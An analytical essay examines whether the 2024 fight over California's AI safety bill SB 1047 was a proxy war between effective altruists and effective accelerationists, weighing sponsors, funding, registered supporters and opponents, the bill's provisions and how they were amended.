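# SB 1047 as a proxy war between effective altruists and accelerationists: how accurate was the framing?

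## The bill, the two movements, and the story told about them

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. Both houses passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. People often describe the fight over the bill as a proxy war between effective altruism (EA) and effective accelerationism (e/acc). EA is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and part of it treats catastrophic AI risk as a top priority. E/acc is a loose, mostly online movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible and opposes most regulation of it. In this account, the two camps were already at odds and would have fought over any bill of its kind. If that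 is right, you could predict someone's view of SB 1047 from the movement they belonged to, and the bill's provisions hardly mattered.

### What the bill required

The duties applied to developers of "covered models". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. A fine-tuned version of such a model (one trained further on new data) also counted if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a June hearing, described the models in question as "not yet known to exist".

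The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same acts by a person would be crimes. The definition covered other comparably serious harms, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

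Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full one on request. The shutdown requirement applied only to training runs and copies under the developer's control. This limit mattered to people who feared that every open-source model they downloaded would contain a kill switch.

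Before release, the developer had to assess the model and put safeguards in place, and it could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies that ran large computing clusters also had duties, chiefly to identify customers renting enough capacity to train a covered model.

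The bill gave enforcement mainly to the Attorney General, who could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could also seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For the least expensive models the bill covered, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $10 million. The bill also protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who took concerns to the state. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry and the open-source community, would have approved changes to the thresholds. The bill also provided for a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, once the legislature funded it.

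Much of the commentary on SB 1047 was about earlier drafts. Until it was amended in August, the bill would have created a regulator called the Frontier Model Division and required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Critics attacked both provisions heavily.

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. The Assembly approved it 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the amended version 30–9 the next day. The quarrel came late in this sequence. Albergotti (2024) reported in *The brewing storm over California's AI bill*, for the news site Semafor, that in February Wiener had thought people might "start yelling at me" and was pleased that nobody had. A standing feud between two movements should have produced some reaction by then, though perhaps few people in either camp were reading state bills yet.

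The bill's ideas survived its veto. Newsom later signed a narrower law, SB 53. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarises it as a duty to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with protection for whistleblowers. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not apply to those hacks, and Wiener called that a mistake. In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on kill switches and mandatory independent verification, both similar to provisions in the bill he had vetoed.

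### Where the two movements came from

Effective altruism grew out of an argument about charity. GiveWell, which ranks charities by the good they do per dollar, began in 2007. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011.

Part of the movement then turned to longtermism, the view that the lives of future people matter about as much as the lives of people now. *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, a hostile article published by the libertarian magazine Reason while the bill was before the Assembly, says that in this view extinction "imposes infinite costs", so any risk of it, however small, outweighs everything else. That overstates the reasoning, which requires only a very large loss. If extinction would prevent an enormous number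 of future lives, then slightly reducing its probability can do more good than most other things a donor could fund. Effective altruists who also think that advanced AI could cause extinction therefore have a reason to spend money on AI policy.

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker most closely tied to EA, drew mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was another large donor to work on AI risk. Many AI safety groups have EA funding or staff. AI safety and EA still differ, since a person can fear an AI catastrophe without having any view on how to do the most good per dollar.

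Effective accelerationism is the younger and much less substantial movement. It appeared on Twitter in 2022, and its name plays on effective altruism. Its best-known founder posted as "Beff Jezos" until December 2023, when Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Its adherents see technological growth as something close to a law of nature and regard attempts to slow it as futile or harmful. Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), raised the movement's profile in October 2023 when he listed two of its pseudonymous founders among the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

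This difference makes the account harder to test than it looks. Open Philanthropy published its grants, so anyone can check whether a group took its money. Effective accelerationism had no comparable grantmaker and no membership roll, and a person joined by putting "e/acc" in a social media profile. Evidence of an EA connection is therefore much easier to find than evidence of an e/acc one, so a writer who looks for both will tend to find more of the former.

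### Who told it this way

The phrase "proxy war" summarizes the coverage of SB 1047, but searches turn up no major outlet that used it. Several chose plainer words, and Axios' headline, *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024), is typical. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Kohler and Klaus introduced the bill as one that had "exposed divisions within the AI community" (*A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, 2024). Still, the idea of two warring camps was fairly common, and some people stated it outright.

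The earliest dated version those searches found is Gizmodo's *AI’s Future Hangs in the Balance With California Law*, from June 2024, which gives almost the whole proxy-war account in the reporter's own voice. The reporter wrote that AI had for years been split into "accel" and "decel", people who want to speed the technology up and people who want to slow it down. The article said the split had reached the national news when OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and that a California bill was now "making this fight political".

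The sorting was rough, though. The writer grouped venture capitalists, startup founders, AI researchers and open-source leaders as accels, "or at least, that's where they land on this issue". If, as that qualification suggests, they counted as accels because they opposed the bill, the label can't explain their opposition.

In an interview with Goldman (2024) for *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, published by Fortune on 15 July, Wiener compared the fight to "Jets vs Sharks", the rival gangs of *West Side Story*, and added, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is." He had just published a letter answering attacks on the bill from a16z and from Y Combinator, a startup incubator. Goldman described the two sides as AI safety experts and top venture capitalists. Those are only loosely two movements, since investing in startups is an occupation.

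The same article quotes Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator and an opponent of the bill, responding to a list of EA-affiliated groups that supported it. "EA just doing EA things," he wrote. The offhand remark implies that readers know enough about a bill once they know who is behind it.

Goldman then argued that the two-camp story was too shallow. The debate might look at first like a clash between "doomers" (a mostly hostile label for people who warn of an AI catastrophe) and accelerationists, Goldman wrote, but the image of a gang war "belies the seriousness of the issues". Many people wanted regulation to deal with bias, privacy and lost jobs, while others worried that it would entrench a few large developers.

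This complaint is fair, but it does not settle whether the framing was accurate, because movements usually fight over serious issues. Some of the issues on Goldman's list were also not at stake in SB 1047. Wiener pointed out in the same interview that other California bills dealt with algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes.

Opponents of the bill attributed it to one movement, effective altruism. A writer in Reason called SB 1047 and a more drastic federal proposal "products of a radical E.A. faction". The writer warned that developers would have to "prove a negative to a hostile regulator" and that the Frontier Model Division, "likely staffed with E.A.-influenced AI doomers", could block research it disliked. In June, however, committee staff wrote that the bill created no licensing regime, banned no model for its size alone, and prohibited use only in extreme cases. Under the final text,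 developers do their own assessments, and no regulator approves models before release. The Reason writer's alarm rested partly on the bill's vague drafting, which was a legitimate complaint, and partly on a guess about who would get the jobs. That guess was based on a belief about the people behind the bill, not on anything in its text.

Dean Ball made the most developed argument of this kind in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, written for the technology outlet Pirate Wires as the bill neared its last votes in August. Ball opposed the bill and was then a research fellow at the market-oriented Mercatus Center. He gave two reasons why Wiener kept going against so much resistance. The first was the "longstanding influence" of effective altruists over the senator. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to the campaign for more housing, a cause Wiener championed,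 including $500,000 to a group that sponsored one of his housing bills. The second was the California legislature's idea of itself as the country's technology regulator.

The housing money shows that Wiener and EA donors shared a cause, but it is weak evidence about where his views on AI came from. Ball's other explanation does not involve EA. A legislature that likes to regulate technology for the whole country might have taken up AI no matter who asked it to.

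Some opponents went further. *Block SB 1047*, a post in From the New World, a newsletter that campaigned against the bill, called the Center for AI Safety "an extremist organization". The center was one of the bill's co-sponsors, the outside organisations that formally promote a bill and help to shape it. A later essay in the newsletter defined AI safety itself as the "fusion of Effective Altruism and pre-existing political interests to control AI", which ties AI safety to effective altruism regardless of who funded what. But the essay also says that the movement's original reasoning gave way during the debate to familiar arguments about terrorism, social media and party politics, which fits poorly with the proxy-war account.

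In December, Techdirt's *2024* (2024), a recap of the year by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who also writes a newsletter called AI Panic, presented SB 1047 as a "cautionary tale". In her account, "EA-backed AI safety groups" had supported the bill, and academics and startup founders, caught off guard, had formed a coalition against it. Weiss-Blatt put EA money for work on existential risk from AI at $1.6 billion. That figure is a poor guide to what anyone could spend on a California bill, because about two fifths of it is the wealth of one organisation, the Future of Life Institute, and nearly all of that wealth came from a single cryptocurrency donation.

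Supporters had their own version of the story, in which the opponents were accelerationists. Sunny Gandhi was vice president of political affairs at Encode Justice, a youth group that also co-sponsored the bill. In *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point*, a guest commentary for the California news site CalMatters, he wrote that "some" of the fiercest opposition came from the "effective accelerationist" wing of Silicon Valley, whom he called "tech zealots". But he gave at least as much space to Google and Meta, which he accused of lobbying against commitments they had already made in public.

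Wiener may also have used the label, but the evidence is second-hand. Ball wrote that the senator dismissed his critics as "a vocal minority of billionaire accelerationists", but the wording is Ball's, and he quoted no statement in which Wiener used it. Albergotti quotes milder language from Wiener, who complained of "the loudest voices" and said that the bill had begun as a grassroots effort with help from people in San Francisco's hacker houses.

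These accounts differ, and hardly anyone outside Gizmodo described a war between two movements. The opponents saw a single movement, EA, against nearly everyone else. Ball counted academics, investors, founders, big technology companies and members of Congress on his side. Gandhi saw zealots and large companies against the public, and cited a poll in which 82 per cent of voters supported the bill's core provisions. Writers called the other side a movement but almost never their own. One partial exception is the blogger Scott Alexander, long close to effective altruism, who called his account *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. The two-sided picture comes mostly from combining the accusations each side made against the other.

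### Three claims to check

The proxy-war account bundles together three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

1. The two movements supplied the organisations and the money on each side. This is the easiest to check, from sponsor lists, grants and lobbying records. In June the committee staff listed three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Among the opponents they named the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. For the claim to hold, the links have to exist on both sides. A bill with EA money behind it and the Chamber of Commerce against it would be a different kind of fight.

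2. People took their positions out of allegiance to a movement, and the bill's text and their own interests had little to do with it. Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, came close to this when he said that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". But an investor who expects to lose money would do the same without belonging to any movement. The journalist Dylan Matthews, quoted in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought companies resisting regulation was "the most classic story in all of politics" and found it odd that reporters treated it as news. Tan's later explanation also points to interests. In Garry's List's *The BASED Act Comes for Big Tech*, he wrote that SB 1047 had threatened startups, and that he had since joined Wiener in backing another bill, SB 1074, because it would protect them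 from the largest companies. People explain themselves generously after the fact, so the better test is behaviour: whether people moved when the text changed, and whether members of the same movement ended up on different sides.

3. The contest between the movements decided the outcome. This asks the most of the evidence. Activists can start a fight, and supply most of its insults, without settling it. The legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins and one man vetoed it, so the claim stands or falls on what moved Newsom.

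## Who backed the bill

Effective altruist money backed one of the bill's three co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Encode Justice had weaker links to the movement, and Economic Security California Action, which was mainly concerned about how few companies control the computing power that AI needs, had the weakest. The claim that effective altruists were behind the bill is therefore partly true.

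### The three co-sponsors

The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a charity run by Dan Hendrycks. Ball put Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS at nearly $10 million by the time Wiener asked CAIS for help. US tax law limits how much a charity can lobby. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast in May 2024 that CAIS had been getting "lots of inquiries from policymakers, including Senator Wiener" and wanted a body that could do policy work directly. Brandon Gorrell quoted him that July in Pirate Wires (2024), and Calvin then told the outlet that CAIS had set up the fund after Wiener asked it to co-sponsor a bill.

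In both versions Wiener went to CAIS, but someone close to the movement may have reached him earlier. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that his ex-girlfriend had once explained AI risk to Wiener and later heard that he had taken it to heart. That account is compatible with a New York Times report, which Alexander also quoted, that the idea came from "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, founders and activists met to talk about the technology.

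Hendrycks published a long defence of the bill's provisions soon after Wiener introduced it, and he testified for it in July. According to a Wikipedia biography, *Dan Hendrycks*, he credits 80,000 Hours, a careers programme with EA links, for turning him towards AI safety, but he denies being an advocate of EA. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) he attacked utilitarians at AI companies, who he thinks might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. Many effective altruists lean utilitarian, so the essay puts some distance between him and them. But it appeared two years after the bill, when association with EA had become politically damaging. That same month, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described the Trump administration's attacks on EA for promoting AI "doom". For a claim about organisations and money,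 the grants are stronger evidence than what Hendrycks calls himself.

Encode Justice had about a thousand young members around the world. Sunny Gandhi spoke for the group at an April hearing, which CalMatters transcribed in *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). He warned of biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are standard AI safety concerns, but he presented them as one more case of governments failing the young, after climate change, gun violence and mental health. Ball and Gorrell traced EA money to CAIS and mentioned none going to Encode. That is only weak evidence that Encode received none, since both wrote mainly about Hendrycks and Wiener.

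Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, was concerned about market power. Its director, Teri Olle, told the same hearing that Meta planned to buy 350,000 specialised chips while Stanford's main AI lab had 68. The group wanted the state to build CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and cloud companies to publish their prices and stop favouring some customers over others. Alexander joked that the group "isn't part of our conspiracy". He credited it with the idea for CalCompute and guessed that somebody had struck a deal to combine two wish lists in one bill. His account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, but it fits what Olle said in public.

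CalCompute also drew support from groups that were usually on opposite sides. The staff analysis for an early hearing, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), quotes a letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, worried that large technology companies would capture the cluster if the state let them pay for it. The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill but praised the cluster.

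### Who wrote it

Ball charged that CAIS had drafted SB 1047 "in all but name", and Gorrell had used almost the same words a month earlier. Neither produced a draft or a witness as evidence. Asked on the podcast who the "author" was, Calvin said that his side gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff "made the final call" on what went in. Calvin had an obvious interest in saying so. Co-sponsors normally help to write bills, so the disagreement is over how much of this one came from CAIS.

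The general idea seems to have been Wiener's. In 2023 he published SB 294, an intent bill announcing that he planned to legislate on AI safety. Calvin said that Wiener then asked CAIS and the other two co-sponsors to help develop the idea. Alexander, who was on their side, agrees that much of the bill's detail came from the three groups.

Ball's own article gives a reason to doubt that CAIS got whatever it wanted. He says CAIS had earlier proposed stringent rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations. The bill's threshold was a thousand times higher. Wiener also told senators in April that some people wanted the state to license models before release, and that he had chosen not to require this. CAIS may have asked for less because it wanted a bill that could pass, but in that case the legislature was already limiting what CAIS could write.

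Committees also rewrote a good deal of the text. After the Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill, Wiener strengthened the whistleblower procedures and clarified what would happen to a developer that made an honest mistake. The changes in June went further. The earlier draft had let a developer avoid most of the duties by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer has to train a model before it can test it. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the complaint and abolished the exemption. The Chamber, which opposed the bill, therefore helped to reshape it, though probably not as it had hoped, since every covered model now faced the full set of duties.

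The staff also made other parts of the bill stricter. They closed a loophole that would have let a developer avoid its duties by copying a model onto different hardware. They also replaced the draft's instruction to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model with a prohibition because, citing a dictionary, they thought "refrain" arguably asked developers only to try. Given these changes and the August amendments, "in all but name" at best describes the first draft.

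### Hendrycks's startup

Gray Swan, an AI security company co-founded by Hendrycks, announced its public launch on 16 July 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly. Critics said that by promoting the bill's testing and audit rules, he was helping to create a market for his own company.

Hendrycks answered the next day that the audits would only check whether a developer had done what it said it did, much as an accounting firm would. He added that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Gorrell argued that an auditor would still need test results, and that a Gray Swan product called Shade could supply them.

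Gorrell's claim has merit on testing, which was in the bill from early on, but is weaker on audits. Until June the bill offered only an optional scheme for accrediting auditors, and the proposal to make audits compulsory came from the Assembly committee's staff.

The dispute ended within days. On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that it took no position on SB 1047 and would not become an auditing company, and that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and remain as an unpaid adviser. Fortune (2024) later described the divestment as a response to the criticism. Supporters in turn exaggerated its size. Alexander wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in equity, then corrected himself in a footnote, saying that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less and that the $20 million was an offer of shares in Elon Musk's company xAI, which Hendrycks says he turned down. Hendrycks had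 told TIME that he advised xAI for $1 a year and held no equity in it.

Critics who described the fight over the bill as a proxy war often also charged that Hendrycks backed it so that he could sell software. The two claims fit badly together, because if that was his motive, he was not backing the bill out of loyalty to EA. He gave up his shares in the software company and kept supporting the bill, so money was probably not his main reason.

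### The registered supporters

California's legislative committees name the organisations that register a position on a bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed 41 supporters of SB 1047 in April 2024, and the Assembly privacy committee listed 39 in June. Thirty-six names appear on both lists.

Neither analysis lists supporters' funding, so the count below sorts them by what they do. "AI safety groups" are non-profits and student clubs that research, teach or campaign on severe risks from AI. The count uses them as a proxy for "EA-funded" groups. "Labour" means unions. "Companies and investors" are mostly startups, plus a few small firms identified as businesses only by their names. "Other" covers everyone else, including Encode Justice and the Economic Security group.

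| Type | April | June | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups | 14 | 13 | CAIS Action Fund, Redwood Research, MIT AI Alignment |
| Labour | 1 | 1 | Iron Workers (April), SEIU California (June) |
| Companies and investors | 21 | 20 | Elicit, Gladstone AI, Mythos Ventures |
| Other | 5 | 5 | Encode Justice, Indivisible CA StateStrong |
| Total | 41 | 39 | |

AI safety groups made up about a third of each list and companies about half. Using safety groups as a stand-in for EA may overcount its support, because some may take no EA money, or undercount it, because some startups may have EA founders or investors. Ball called the startups that backed the bill "often EA-aligned". If that were true of every company on the April list, the share of supporters with some EA link would rise from 34 to 85 per cent. That range is too wide to show whether EA supplied most of the registered support.

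The companies were also small, and none of the largest AI developers is on either list. Imbue, a startup, is on the April list but not the June one. Wiener told the Senate that the bill would apply to Imbue and that the company supported it without reservation. The Future of Life Institute is also missing from the June list, and the analysis doesn't explain either absence.

The supporters probably acted less independently than the lists suggest. In June the committee staff quoted a joint letter from "a coalition of labs, startups, and other entities", including the Future Society, an AI policy group. Many of the names may have come from that one letter, which would explain why the two lists are so similar. The Senate analysis cites support from "a host of tech companies and labor organizations", but the only union on its list is the Iron Workers.

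A raw count also weights a student club the same as SEIU California, the service workers' union that joined by June. The Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University first appear in June too, and two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, registered as "support if amended". Though few, these names suggest that support was getting broader before the Assembly voted.

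### How much money

Weiss-Blatt's figure of $1.6 billion makes EA look rich enough to overwhelm a state legislature. An endnote to her Techdirt article itemises only about $1.45 billion of this. It counts the Future of Life Institute's $674 million and about $780 million that Open Philanthropy gave under three headings: potential risks from advanced AI, global catastrophic risks, and "capacity building" for the latter.

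Adding them up combines one organisation's wealth with another's grants to many recipients. Weiss-Blatt treats all three headings as money for AI safety, but global catastrophic risks usually include pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the money may have had little to do with AI. Such money can also go to video channels. Another endnote lists Open Philanthropy grants of $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt, a YouTube channel that makes animated science videos, and $4.3 million to Rational Animations, a similar channel. Together, the two channels received more than CAIS did.

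CAIS received nearly $10 million in grants, about 0.6 per cent of Weiss-Blatt's total. That money went to the charity, which also does research, and not to the Action Fund, which lobbied for the bill. Showing that EA money bought support for SB 1047 would require the Action Fund's budget and its spending on this campaign, and Weiss-Blatt gives neither.

Her figure does support the smaller claim that EA donors had spent years funding a field of researchers and policy staff, who were ready when a legislator wanted help with a bill on catastrophic risk. Ball made a similar point more critically, writing that legislators had turned to such groups because "they were the only ones who showed up".

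### Scientists, actors and unions

The bill's best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted Hinton in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* as saying that nobody had predicted how far AI would go when he was working on early versions of today's algorithms forty years before. Hinton said he was still passionate about AI's promise for science and medicine but wanted "legislation with real teeth" to deal with the risks. Bengio argued for the bill in a Fortune opinion piece on the day of the Assembly vote.

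Ball attributed this to a few eminent academics who lent credibility to EA ideas. Both men had signed CAIS's one-sentence statement in 2023, which called extinction risk from AI a global priority. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed it too, and OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047. People could accept the argument about extinction and still disagree about this bill.

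SAG-AFTRA, the Hollywood performers' union, urged Newsom to sign the bill, as did people in the film industry in a separate open letter. The National Organization for Women, a feminist campaign group, also backed it. In *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024), published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional the day after the veto, Ball wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members. He thought these members knew little about catastrophic risk, that some even dismissed it, and that they backed the bill "because they do not like AI".

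Alexander concedes part of this. He writes that the union's letter made it sound worried about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs, and willing to support almost any bill against AI. He thinks the later open letter showed more specific interest in existential risk. He also names two sympathisers in film: Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whom he calls a long-time effective altruist, and Adam McKay, who directed *Don't Look Up*, a comedy about people ignoring an approaching comet. He does not suggest that they explain the union's position.

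If Ball is right about the actors, they are evidence against the proxy-war account, because an actor who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense and supports SB 1047 to protect a livelihood is not fighting for effective altruism. Ball instead concluded that AI safety risked becoming "just another generic left-wing cause". He was responding partly to Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who had asked whether people worried about existential risk should now join a "popular front" with unions, actors and AI ethics campaigners. Wiblin presumably did not think they were all one movement already.

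Alexander was open to the idea. He had been surprised by how fairly socialist magazines covered the fight, and he quoted a Jacobin article that summed it up as "capitalism versus humanity". In a footnote he admitted that its author, Garrison Lovely, was an effective altruist too.

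## Who fought the bill

Effective accelerationists (e/acc) are harder to find among the opponents of SB 1047 than effective altruists are among its backers. A founder of e/acc sat on the board of one small Washington group that opposed the bill, and Marc Andreessen, whose firm campaigned hardest against it, had publicly praised the movement. The other opponents were mostly business associations, large technology companies, Democrats in Congress, free-market institutes and academics, and few had any visible connection to e/acc.

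### Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator

Andreessen has publicly sympathised with e/acc. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* honoured two of the movement's founders and listed the "enemies" of progress. According to the technology site 404 Media, these included "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", and Andreessen wrote that holding back AI "is a form of murder". Fortune (2023) reported that when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, Andreessen reposted a thread telling "Doomer people" that they had taken their shot. In 2025 his firm posted an interview, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), that covered the movement's "thermodynamic roots".

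No similar statements have turned up from the two a16z partners who argued most publicly against the bill, Martin Casado and Anjney Midha. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) credited Casado with a "winning crusade" against it. Midha said in an interview published by a16z that SB 1047 would be a "regressive tax on AI innovation", because large companies have armies of lawyers and small ones do not. He wanted the state to regulate high-risk applications and malicious users instead.

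Y Combinator organised its own letter. More than 140 technology companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Y Combinator's head, Garry Tan, had mocked EA over the bill, but that alone does not make him an accelerationist.

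On 1 July Wiener (2024) answered both firms in a public letter. He called the claim about jail "categorically false", since perjury means knowingly lying under oath and a wrong prediction about a model is not a lie. He said that the bill did not apply to startups, and that developers could not avoid it by leaving California if they still did business there. He added that he had asked Y Combinator for comments in 2023 and that neither firm had yet sent him a detailed proposal.

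Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August in a fourteen-page letter from its chief legal officer that never mentions effective altruism. Some of its points were good. The bill then set no minimum cost for fine-tuned models, so the $100 million threshold protected startups less well than Wiener had said. The legislature later added the $10 million floor. The firm also accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury, but objected that company officers would have to swear to guesses about how likely and how bad a catastrophe might be. The August amendments removed the perjury clause.

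Other points in the letter were weaker. It warned that three existing models already exceeded the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold counted only the computing used to fine-tune a covered model, and no covered models existed yet. The letter also argued that a developer would need a kill switch even for models outside its control. However, the June text classed an unmodified copy of a model as a "derivative", and the shutdown requirement applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled.

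The firm also said that SB 1047 would violate the US Constitution by burdening interstate commerce too heavily, and that developers could avoid the law by moving out of state. Those claims are hard to reconcile, though lawyers often make conflicting arguments in case one fails.

### The trade associations

Neither a16z nor Y Combinator is among the opponents registered with the two legislative committees. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed nine opponents in April, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 19 in June, including those nine. The table also includes the eight organisations that asked Newsom for a veto in R Street Institute's letter of 27 August, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024).

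| Type | April | June | August letter | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology industry groups | 4 | 6 | 4 | TechNet, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice |
| Other business groups and firms | 5 | 13 | 1 | California Chamber of Commerce, Bay Area Council |
| Policy institutes | 0 | 0 | 2 | R Street Institute, TechFreedom |
| Unclear | 0 | 0 | 1 | Context Fund |
| Total | 9 | 19 | 8 | |

Together the three lists name 25 organisations, none with an evident e/acc link. Context Fund is the hardest to classify. It published an analysis of the bill, which the August letter cites as evidence that academics opposed the bill. If Context Fund turned out to be an e/acc group, it would be the only one identified among the 25. Two more associations, one for software companies and one for life sciences, registered in June as "oppose unless amended".

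This count can miss individual accelerationists, since a trade association's members may include people with "e/acc" in their profiles. But many of these groups are unlikely to be part of an online movement about AI. The June list includes groups representing the state's land title insurers, its fuel retailers and companies that supply roadworks barriers.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked the state in a letter of 8 May to leave AI safety to the federal government (SIIA, 2024). The coalition, which included the software trade association SIIA, called the bill's duties vague and its penalties harsh, and objected that the bill regulated a technology instead of its risky uses. It also predicted that developers would move their training to other states.

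These groups seem to have shared drafts, which is ordinary in lobbying. On 6 August the venture capital industry's trade body, NVCA (2024), wrote that the bill could "stifle innovation, harm California's economy, and undermine America's global leadership in AI". The same words appear in a June letter posted by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), whose ten signatories came mostly from free-market institutes. Ideology did play a part in the opposition, but much of it predated e/acc. Some of the lobbyists had been opposing regulation for decades, and one signatory worked for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, founded in 1984.

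Alliance for the Future, the one clear e/acc organisation, is on neither committee's list of opponents. Its *About Us* describes a Washington non-profit whose members "banded together to oppose the escalating panic around AI", and calls board member Guillaume Verdon "a founder of the Effective Accelerationism movement". The Chamber of Progress, which describes itself as centre-left, included the group among the bill's opponents in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It also listed two of Verdon's fellow board members separately as experts, which makes the group's part in the opposition look slightly larger than it was.

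### Google, Meta and OpenAI

The largest AI developers had the most direct stake in the bill because they were the most likely to train covered models. Google and Meta opposed it openly. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed it, unlike Hinton and Bengio, with whom he shared the Turing Award. He asked whether SB 1047 would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry", as quoted in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law.

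OpenAI at first took no public position and left the opposition to TechNet, a trade group it belonged to. Lovely reports that a company spokeswoman came out against the bill in The New York Times in mid-August. A week later, according to *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024), OpenAI sent Wiener a letter saying that Congress should regulate AI and that companies would leave California if the bill passed. Wiener called the threat to leave a "tired argument".

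The accelerationist label fits these companies poorly. OpenAI's chief executive had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and all three companies had promised the White House that they would manage the risks of their models. They also asked Congress for rules, which an e/acc purist would be unlikely to do. Lovely replies that the request carried little risk for them, because Republicans had promised to block any serious federal law. If he is right, the companies wanted to avoid binding rules, a common aim in regulated industries that doesn't depend on accelerationist beliefs.

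### Democrats in Congress

Zoe Lofgren, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, was the senior Democrat on the House science committee. She wrote to Wiener on 7 August, saying that she rarely gave the state legislature her views (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She thought the science of AI safety was too young to write into law. She also said that the bill "seems heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs.

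An accelerationist would not want laws against those harms either. Lofgren asked for a different kind of AI regulation, much like the critics Goldman had described as worried about bias and privacy. Her description of the bill was also slightly inaccurate, since its threshold of $500 million in damage is far below extinction.

On 15 August Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House, including Ro Khanna, who also represented part of Silicon Valley, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They argued that developers could not control everything users did with a model. Four days later, after the amendments, they wrote to the Assembly's speaker that the bill had improved but still had "substantial problems". Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

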